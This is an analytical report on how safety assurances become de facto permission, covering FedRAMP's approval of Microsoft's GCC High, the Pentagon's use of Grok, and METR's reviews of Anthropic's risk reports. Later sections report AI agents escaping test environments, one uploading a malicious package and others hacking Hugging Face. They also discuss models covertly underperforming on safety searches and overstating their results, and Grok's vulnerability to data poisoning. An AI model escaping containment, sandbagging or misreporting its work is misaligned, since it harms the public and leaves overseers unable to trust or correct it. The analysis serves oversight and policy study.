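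Microsoft blames FedRAMP for much of this. John Bergin, the company's main contact with the programme, said there was no standard for the diagrams and called the requests a "rock fetching exercise". Microsoft also said it had supplied "comprehensive documentation" and found other ways to share the information. A supplier without a written standard can have trouble knowing when it has done enough. But the reviewers needed to know where the data was unprotected, regardless of how the diagrams were drawn.

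In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorised. After a call from the White House's chief information security officer, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, believed he had support for standing firm. His staff had spent 480 hours on the GCC High review and held 18 "technical deep dive" sessions without getting the diagrams. He ended the review in October, which meant Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted an authorisation.

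The refusal didn't last. At a meeting that December, Bergin said FedRAMP "should essentially just accept" the findings of the Justice Department and the outside assessor. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, backed him and criticised FedRAMP's work, according to two people who were there. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and the GCC High decisions.

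A new FedRAMP director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in the summer of 2024. His team put the diagrams aside and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. They got through two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems, including with how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. They reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

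FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024 anyway. In its summary, the team explained that refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". It thought authorisation with conditions for continued oversight was a "better value". In an attached cover report, FedRAMP described the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and urged agencies to review the file carefully.

Formally, this was a conditional authorisation. The cover report contained much of what a risk acceptance needs, but FedRAMP did not accept the risks on the agencies' behalf. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" and that it gives agencies the information to decide. But the law requires agencies to presume that FedRAMP's assessment is adequate. If an agency official relies on that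 presumption without reading the cover report, nobody has decided whether GCC High is secure enough for that agency.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether GCC High was secure, so the case doesn't show that it is insecure. Microsoft stands by the product and says that it has met FedRAMP's conditions and that it never received the critical findings of 2024. GSA didn't answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but said FedRAMP now has stronger oversight.

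One of the unknowns later came to light. Microsoft had used China-based engineers to help maintain government systems, including GCC High. The Justice Department barred non-citizens from such work without a waiver, and the security plan Microsoft gave the department didn't mention foreign engineers. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about them before 2020, but a department employee said officials learned of the arrangement from ProPublica's reporting. Microsoft has since ended the arrangement. The Pentagon had the same problem, and *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (Dudley, 2025) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying the practice was "designed to comply with contracting rules" but exposed his department to "unacceptable risk".

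### The assessors' private warnings

Microsoft hired Coalfire and then Kratos to assess GCC High. FedRAMP knew that firms might hesitate to criticise a client that pays them, so it encouraged assessors to share concerns confidentially. A former reviewer told ProPublica that both firms did so in 2020, admitting that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed for a proper assessment. The reviewer said both had nevertheless recommended the product.

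Kratos denies this account. It says it would never sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet, that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams, and that its talks with FedRAMP were ordinary collaboration. Coalfire declined to respond, and Microsoft said it knew of no private warnings. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, and Kratos could have lost its accreditation as a result. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training.

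If the reviewer is right, the private channel gave FedRAMP useful information but left everyone else with a misleading report. An agency that read the official assessment would have found a recommendation, while the firm that wrote it was privately telling FedRAMP that it couldn't see enough. GSA says that an assessor in this position should record the problem as a formal finding, which would also give the supplier a chance to fix it. A firm that fears losing a client has a reason to tell FedRAMP privately instead.

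### Use during the review

A slow review normally costs a supplier sales, which gives it a reason to answer questions quickly. That reason is much weaker if customers can use the product in the meantime. Suppose a supplier earns $100 million a year while its review is pending, $120 million once it is authorised and $20 million if the reviewer rejects it. Handing over full documentation would settle the matter, with a 70% chance of authorisation and a 30% chance of rejection. The supplier's expected income would then be

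$$0.7 \times 120 + 0.3 \times 20 = 90$$

so it does better by leaving the review unfinished. If it earned nothing while waiting, it would hand over the documents at once.

The rules would have rewarded a supplier for stalling, but that doesn't show that Microsoft stalled on purpose. The company wanted the authorisation badly, and Bergin complained to a Justice official that the delay kept it from taking the product "into the market full sail". Two people who had helped build Microsoft's government cloud services told ProPublica that its engineers had struggled for years to map its old code, so the diagrams may have been hard to produce.

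Allowing use during a review can be reasonable. FedRAMP had a long backlog, and the Justice Department considered the cloud an improvement on its old data centres. If the existing system is worse, making agencies wait isn't cautious. That argument is strongest when the review takes a few months. When it takes nearly five years, the provisional arrangement becomes the normal one without anyone having to decide to extend it.

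### The rising cost of withdrawal

Leaving a system is expensive once staff have moved their email and files to it. Suppose a serious security flaw would cost an agency $100 million. Before deployment, choosing another product would cost an extra $5 million, so the agency should refuse the product if it thinks the chance of a flaw is above 5%. After deployment, switching would cost $40 million, so the agency should switch only if it thinks the chance is above 40%. An agency that puts the chance at 20% should therefore refuse the product before deployment but keep it afterward, even though it has learned nothing new.

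FedRAMP's reasoning in 2024 could therefore have been sound at the time. A refusal would have disrupted agencies that depended on GCC High, and some might have kept using it without any conditions. Those consequences are a reason to let existing users continue, but they have little bearing on whether an agency that hasn't moved yet should do so. The threshold for that agency is still 5%, and the authorisation didn't distinguish between the two groups.

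Suppliers can also make a system cheap to adopt even when it will be expensive to replace. ProPublica compares recent federal AI deals, which offered agencies ChatGPT for $1, Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents, with a free security upgrade that Microsoft once gave government customers. When Microsoft's free trial ended, switching to a competitor would have been cumbersome and costly, so the customers had little choice but to pay for more expensive subscriptions. Microsoft said its "sole goal" had been to support an urgent government request. Whatever the supplier's motive, an agency can easily approve a 42-cent purchase without asking whether it could later stop using the product.

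### Information cascades

An agency may reasonably treat another agency's adoption of a service as evidence that the service is sound. When many agencies do this in turn, they can create an information cascade, in which later adopters follow earlier ones regardless of their own evidence. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the effect in 1992.

Suppose half of all cloud services are secure, and an agency adopts any service that it thinks is more likely secure than not. A large department decides first, and its reviews are right 80% of the time. Nine smaller agencies decide after it, and their reviews are right 60% of the time. Each can see who has adopted the service but can't see anyone else's review.

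The large department's review is favourable, so it adopts the service. That makes the odds 4 to 1 that the service is secure. The second agency's own review is unfavourable, and it updates the odds:

$$4 \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 2.67$$

The service still looks 73% likely to be secure, so the second agency adopts it. It would have done so whatever its own review found, so the third agency learns nothing about the service from that choice. The third agency and all the later ones are therefore in the same position as the second, and ten agencies end up using the service on the evidence of one review.

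If all nine smaller agencies had unfavourable reviews and shared them, they would put the chance that the service is secure at about 9%. A newcomer who mistook the ten adoptions for ten favourable reviews would put it above 99%. Someone who sees only the adoptions should put it at 80%, the same as after the first adoption.

A cascade is easy to break because little evidence supports it. In this example, one published unfavourable review that is right 90% of the time would lower the probability from 80% to about 31%, so the next agency would refuse.

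GCC High partly fits this pattern. ProPublica reports that the Justice Department's authorisation was a signal to other agencies that the product met federal standards. The signal may not have deserved much weight, because the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes, found around that time that agency reviews were sometimes poor. But nobody has shown that the later agencies had doubts and set them aside. Some may have chosen GCC High after their own careful review.

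FedRAMP should have been able to break any cascade, since it had reviewed the product itself and wasn't satisfied. It authorised the product because refusal would cause disruption, and never treated the product's popularity as proof of security. But an agency that saw only the authorisation would naturally count it as another favourable review, even though the review had been unfavourable.

### Why warnings spread less than the status

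A product's status tends to spread more easily than a warning about it. The status is short and public, and the supplier benefits from repeating it, while a warning is usually longer and harder to understand, and fewer people gain by passing it on. Microsoft marketed GCC High to defence contractors as meeting FedRAMP's requirements while the review was still open, and companies such as Boeing bought it. FedRAMP's doubts stayed inside the government until ProPublica published them.

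The more offices information passes through, the more likely a warning is to be lost. Suppose a reviewer reports to an agency's security office, which briefs a programme manager, who advises a contractor. If everyone passes on the word "authorised" but each passes on the warning only half the time, the contractor has a 1 in 8 chance of hearing it.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a security weakness would help attackers. But disclosing that reviewers had examined only two of the services would have been very useful to buyers, with little benefit to attackers.

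### Grok at the Pentagon

The US Defense Department's use of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, raises similar questions, but the stakes are much higher and less information is public. In July 2025, the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In February 2026, a defence official confirmed that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

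The Pentagon was in a hurry. Until then, Anthropic's Claude had been the only model available in those systems, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted models it could use for "all lawful purposes", and xAI accepted that standard.

The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) appeared four days after the Axios report. According to people familiar with the matter, a classified National Security Agency (NSA) review in November 2024 had found security concerns with Grok that other models, including Claude, didn't share. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office had declined to pursue Grok, partly because xAI hadn't tried hard enough to find weaknesses by attacking its own system. More recent tests reportedly found Grok unusually vulnerable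 to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on. The sources also said that Grok imitated an adversary well in war games.

The Journal also reported that the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, Matthew Johnson, had stepped down partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. His team had earlier sent memos about Grok's safety problems up the chain of command. His departure is a matter of record, but the reason comes from unnamed sources. When the Journal asked him about it, he pointed to a post praising his team and saying it had faced "impossible situations".

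Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) quotes the Journal as saying that the warnings came before the Pentagon's decision. The people who made the agreement could therefore have known about the warnings, though the timing doesn't show that they did.

GSA's handling of Grok shows how an agency can announce that a model is available separately from its own warnings about that model. In September 2025, the agency announced a purchasing deal, and its press release quoted Musk as saying that xAI's models were "now unlocked for every federal agency". Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business* (2025) reported that the administration had approved Grok for official use by every agency. The deal set a price and offered an "upgrade path" to FedRAMP, which suggests that agencies buying the basic version were not yet getting a FedRAMP-authorised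 service. Meanwhile, according to the Journal's sources, GSA kept Grok off its own site for trying out AI models, largely because of safety concerns. An internal GSA report said that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing service, replied that the agency rigorously evaluates such models, including xAI's, and had followed its procedures.

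### Senator Warren's question

On 15 March 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth that it was unclear what assurances xAI had given about Grok's security, data handling and safety controls, and whether the department had evaluated them before allowing access to classified systems (Warren, 2026). She asked for a copy of the agreement and for any testing the department had done. She also asked what would prevent Grok from contributing to mistaken targeting decisions.

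Warren's letter adds little independent evidence about Grok's use in government, because it relies on the Journal's reporting for the NSA review, the data-poisoning tests and the memos. She is also a longstanding critic of Musk. But her question doesn't depend on whether the sources are right, because the department could answer it by saying what it had tested.

Warren asked for a reply by 30 March, and the department doesn't appear to have published one. It may have answered her privately. When she asked about the xAI contract the previous September, a spokesperson said only that the department "responds directly to the author" of such letters (DefenseScoop, *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*). In July 2026 she was still pressing the department and its suppliers, this time to release the full text of the agreements (Office of Senator Elizabeth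 Warren, *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts*, 2026).

By then the department had made Grok part of its operations. In May, it announced agreements with eight companies, including Musk's SpaceX, to deploy AI on classified networks. According to MeriTalk, the agreements cover Impact Level 6, for information up to the secret level, and Impact Level 7, for highly restricted classified data.

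In June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a federal court in a sworn statement that Grok was part of Maven Smart Systems, which the military uses for targeting, intelligence and other work (Terrill, 2026, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*). Many headlines credited Grok with helping to strike 2,000 targets in Iran. In the text quoted in Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Stanley said that Maven enabled those strikes within 96 hours. Terrill reports that he also gave Grok some of the credit, calling the example "a testament" to the operational efficiency that Grok had made possible. But he didn't explain how operators had used Grok, so the statement establishes that it was in the targeting system but not how much any strike depended on it.

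Stanley made his statement in a lawsuit about air pollution. The civil rights organisation NAACP had sued xAI over gas turbines that power its data centres. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the suit threatened national security because it sought to cut off power to AI that supports military operations. E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* quotes the department as calling Grok's availability "a matter of paramount national security", partly because only three models were suitable for critical work across secret and top-secret networks.

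The government made this argument less than four months after the agreement on classified use. In October, xAI went further and told an appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports that the trial judge let the government join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the suit on its own.

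The lawsuit isn't about whether Grok is safe, and lawyers have good reason to exaggerate how much their side would lose. Still, an official who wanted to suspend Grok for more testing would now face the argument that FedRAMP's reviewers found decisive with GCC High. Officials need not always be persuaded by it. The Pentagon ordered staff to remove Claude from its national security systems in early 2026, even though officials had admitted that replacing it would be very difficult. It accepted that difficulty in a dispute over terms of use, so it could presumably do so over safety.

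Grok took longer to reach GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. Hegseth said in January that it would go live "later this month", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, but it went live only on 31 August. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) notes that the department's press releases indicate clearance at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data. This is some evidence that officials examined how the service protects data, but it doesn't answer Warren's question about mistaken targeting.

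### Whether Grok is a case of de facto permission

Grok's case differs from GCC High's because the government seems to have had plenty of independent evidence about Grok, much of it unfavourable if the Journal's sources are right. The public can't tell whether the people who approved Grok for classified use had read and weighed that evidence.

Officials may have tested Grok thoroughly, fixed the problems and kept the results classified. Or a named official may have read the warnings and decided that the military's need for a replacement for Claude outweighed them. That would be a risk acceptance, which is a decision even if critics think it was a bad one. It would be de facto permission if the officials who signed the agreement assumed that someone else had dealt with safety, and the people who then connected Grok to Maven took the agreement as proof that someone had. The public record doesn't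 show which of these happened.

Further scrutiny may help. In July 2026, the DoW Office of Inspector General began checking the status of unfinished recommendations on the department's AI policies. Some came from a November 2024 evaluation of how the department's AI office governs and buys AI, so they predate the xAI contract.

In October, two senators proposed a law for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These companies would have to report security incidents and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards, and certify at least every 90 days that what they had told the Pentagon was still accurate. The Pentagon would then receive regular written assurances from xAI, but it would still need someone to check them.

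## Safety claims in developers' own decisions

Before xAI could certify anything to the Pentagon, it would have to decide that its model was safe enough to release. A developer making that decision relies on its own assurance, and no buyer is there to ask for better evidence. A good decision then depends on whether people inside the company question one another's judgements and on what the company lets outsiders see.

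### From a threshold to a release

A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, usually has a safety policy that lists the model abilities it considers most worrying, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. Staff test a new model and judge whether it has crossed any threshold. If it has, they add safeguards, such as classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Senior people then approve the release, and the company publishes a system card.

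At each step, someone records an uncertain judgement as a category, and the people responsible for the next step may see only that category.

| Step | What staff have to judge | What later decisions take as given |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a threshold | How much ability would be dangerous | A named level, such as "high" |
| Testing | Whether the tests brought out everything the model can do | A score |
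| Comparing the model with the threshold | What the score means, and what the tests missed | "Not crossed" |
| Adding safeguards | Whether they would stop a determined user | "Safeguards in place" |
| Sign-off | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | "Approved" |
| Writing the system card | How to summarise all of this | "Low risk" |

Suppose a team is 80% sure that a model is below a threshold and records "not crossed". For each of the next two versions, staff look only at what has changed and are 90% sure that the changes don't matter. If the judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$, or about 65%, but the record for the third version is still just "not crossed".

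In its August 2026 Risk Report, a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its models, Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low" but was noticeably less sure of it, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reader who compared only the ratings would have missed this drop in confidence. The company's best tests had saturated, which means that models scored too highly for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one.

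In the other example, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safeguard classifier and revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who relied on the category "safeguards in place" during those months was relying on a partly untrue claim. Anthropic volunteered the information, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing mistakes it could have kept quiet, presuming that it hadn't left out the worst ones.

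### Who signs and who checks

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these documents often, so their contents depend on the version.

| Policy | Who decides | Who outside the company checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", with oversight by the board | Outside reviewers, for risk reports that meet certain conditions |
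| OpenAI, April 2025 | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group of staff and overseen by a board committee | Outside testers, when OpenAI thinks deeper testing is warranted and feasible |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | An internal governance body, which must find the safety argument adequate | Outside experts, where the company considers it appropriate |

Anthropic revised its policy again in July 2026. Under all three policies, people inside the company make the decision, and the company has a large say in when outsiders take part. A board can overrule managers, but its members will probably depend on the staff's account of the tests.

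Government testing fills only part of the gap, because developers can decline to submit their models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose not to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute in September 2026. In December, a British minister told Parliament that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", but did not list the models (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026). Both accounts can be accurate if the institute tests most leading models but not all of them. A buyer who read only the minister's answer could easily assume that the institute had tested the model they were about to buy.

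### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done some of the most detailed outside checks on a developer's threshold judgements. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. METR takes donations. The companies do not pay it, but they give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

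If each AI model helps to build a better one, abilities could grow faster than Anthropic's capacity to test and control them. Anthropic's policy therefore has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions for this threshold in the policy's July version. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research. Second, the increase must plausibly be due to AI automating the work rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

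Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that the risk was low, but METR's May review found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion (METR, 2026). The report's evidence included a survey of staff who used the models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. METR also noted that the report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see. METR objected to the report's argument, so Anthropic's conclusion could still have been right.

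In August, Anthropic again assessed how much AI was speeding up its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's production software, and that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the version METR read in private, which was less definite. In the public report, the speedup was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible".

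From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but the choice matters because the threshold is exactly 2. Readers told only "not yet" would not know that the estimate was close to it. If the estimate's error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, though not to zero.

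METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

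### What METR saw in October

On the same day, METR released a separate study of how quickly Anthropic was progressing by October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, records of computing power and forecasts for a future model.

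METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate draws partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included other developers' models, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were.

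METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in the pace of progress. By that guess, if the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It was less sure that progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to messier work, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

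The public can check only part of this. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's reason was that the confidential details could help its competitors speed up. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks that could slow the trend.

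METR could at least disclose that material had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it. It published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the argument has gaps, which they wouldn't know from an ordinary company document. METR acknowledged that readers still have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

Brinsa notes that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It could check whether Anthropic had interpreted a score sensibly, but it couldn't rerun the test that produced it. METR had even less evidence for an earlier review, which covered the August report's section on misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal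 report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

### The threshold in Anthropic's securities filing

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the United States, this requires filing an S-1, which describes the company's business and risks to investors. In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or read the unredacted version, thought the company had already crossed it.

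Under the policy, expecting such progress is enough, so Anthropic could declare that it had met the threshold before observing any, and the category would be the same as if it had observed the progress.

The basis would still matter to anyone checking the declaration, because outsiders with access could compare an observed rate with the data, while an expectation depends on forecasts that may be confidential. METR's estimate that the doubling was probably already happening doesn't show that the filing was wrong to treat the crossing as still to come, because METR and the policy use different baselines. Suppose Anthropic's models had gained an average of 10 points a year during METR's baseline period and 12 points a year during their fastest sustained stretch. A current rate of 20 points a year would be twice the average but only 1.67 times the fastest rate. METR's finding would then be correct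 even though Anthropic had not yet observed a crossing.

Securities law penalises misleading statements to investors, which gave Anthropic a reason to disclose risks early. The warning may also have benefited the company commercially, because rapid progress attracts investors.

Later that month, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next frontier model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was at least six weeks and that the company would move more than 100 technical employees to projects that included alignment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he was holding the company to a higher standard and not responding to a specific incident. Anthropic will judge its own progress, and, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*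 (Johnson, 2026), Amodei might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

The description of the delay changed as it spread. David Reed, the British MP whose question the minister answered, asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the "release" of its next model, but the six-week delay was to pretraining. It has no effect on the models people already use and doesn't commit the company to any particular release date.

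A release decision can also come too late to control some risks, because staff may use an unreleased model to build its successor. Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Two weeks gives staff some time to find problems, but METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment.

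### Tests that weren't isolated

Developers also rely on assurances about the tests themselves, such as that a model under test can't affect anything outside the test. Gangwar reports that AI models have broken out of closed test environments, and that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software.

"This environment is isolated" is a safety assurance about one configuration at one time, so a later change to the network can make it false even if nobody changes the test. Staff who treat it as settled may skip the obvious precaution of checking before each test that the environment has no outside connection, and of setting an alarm that stops the test if one appears later. Ideally, someone other than the environment's builder would do the checking, since the builder is likely to overlook the same mistake twice.

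A company that runs many tests needs this even if its engineers rarely make mistakes. Suppose 1 test environment in 500 has a faulty connection, and a developer builds 1,000 environments independently. The chance that at least one is faulty is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{1000} \approx 86\%$$

If a check catches 95% of the faults, the chance that one gets through falls to about 10%.

A developer can't count on a model's caution to contain a test that is meant to find out how the model behaves, even though a cautious model might notice that its surroundings were real and stop, limiting the harm.

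In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of a parliamentary committee then asked the British government how confident it was that developers' pre-deployment tests were robust enough. If a developer has misunderstood what its test environment is connected to, outsiders have reason to ask what else it has assumed about the test.

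A developer could cut off live internet access for all its tests, which would reduce the danger but make the tests less realistic. This also works only if somebody confirms that the access is off.

### Safety evidence that models help to write

Developers increasingly use AI to produce the evidence on which they base these decisions. Models write test code, grade answers, analyse results and draft reports. Even METR used AI in its assessment of Anthropic, which gave it free use of its models, mostly used for data analysis. METR's check therefore wasn't entirely separate from the technology it was checking, though this doesn't make its figures wrong.

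An AI judge can be too lenient, as GPT-5.5 was in Afrasyab's medical tests. A model might also do worse on a safety task than it could, without disclosing this.

If a model makes a poor attempt and presents it as a real one, the researchers may conclude that the idea failed. An open refusal would do less damage, because they would know that they still have to do the work some other way.

Even a modest drop in effort could matter a great deal in a search for safety flaws. Suppose a developer thinks a system is 70% likely to be free of serious flaws, and that an unsafe system would have ten. A model searching for them has a 16% chance of finding each one when it works normally, and a 10% chance when it covertly does worse. The chance that it finds none of the ten is

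$$0.84^{10} \approx 17\% \quad\text{or}\quad 0.90^{10} \approx 35\%$$

A search that finds nothing should raise the developer's confidence that the model has no serious flaws to about 93% in the first case but only to 87% in the second. A developer that didn't know about the drop would put the chance of serious flaws at 7% when it should be 13%. The rates in this example are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure them for its own model.

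The model can introduce a separate error by overstating its results in the write-up. A developer can catch this fairly easily when it already knows the right answer or can measure the result itself.

Most safety research has no such answer key. If a model reports that it searched thoroughly and found no way around a safeguard, a manager who reads only the summary can't tell whether the safeguard is strong or the search was superficial. The manager would need the code and raw results, and someone would have to rerun at least some of the work. Giving the task to a second copy of the same model adds little, because it may hold back in the same way. One way to measure the problem is to plant known flaws and count how many the model finds.

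Developers will mostly use models to look for faults and build safeguards. In that work, both poor effort and an inflated account of it would make the system look safer than it is. An overstated write-up could also have the opposite effect, by leading a company to overestimate how much AI was speeding up its research and so declare too early that a threshold had been crossed.

### Confidentiality, speed and expertise

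Confidentiality is one real reason for developers to make these judgements themselves. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report, and the company refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads the company's UK business, wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and said that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions.

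The argument is partly about safety, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research could speed up the race that worries the committee. But that is a much better reason for not publishing the evidence than for showing it to no one. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne also thought the refusal reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety. A committee of politicians might leak the document or lack the training to interpret it, though it could ask a technical adviser to read it confidentially.

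Speed is harder for outside reviewers to deal with. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's July models sixteen weeks after the date those doubts applied to. If the pace of progress has doubled, those sixteen weeks brought as much progress as thirty-two weeks used to. A developer that waited for such a review before every release would fall behind its competitors, and the review might describe a model that staff had already replaced. Reviewers who work inside the company all year would have less catching up to do. Amodei has called for evaluators embedded in the leading companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also supports giving independent evaluators access like that of employees, according to Chan and Huamani.

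A developer's staff know which tests are broken and which results surprised people. Outsiders without that knowledge can be badly out of date. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration before it saw the data. But being close to the work doesn't guarantee good estimates. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's overall progress was about 2 times faster. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for a training run to finish. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

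Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A small outside team had reached them in eleven weeks, which suggests that it had mainly lacked the data before.

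## Who can validate a claim independently

METR's reviews of Anthropic were only partly independent. Anthropic didn't pay for them, but it decided how much of the evidence the public could read.

### The parts of independence

An assessor's independence depends on at least five things: who chooses the assessor, who pays it, what it may see, who controls what it publishes, and who can overrule it. An assessor can be free in one respect and constrained in another, so a buyer who reads "independently assessed" needs to ask about each.

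A developer that chooses its assessor usually also pays it, and can avoid strict assessors without asking anyone for a favourable report. Brundage and colleagues want payment not to depend on the result, but they point out that an auditor may still expect its next contract or continued access to depend on it. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees is a common warning sign. A firm that worked only for leading AI developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, and might have trouble finding that many. Many people who know enough to audit these companies also own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

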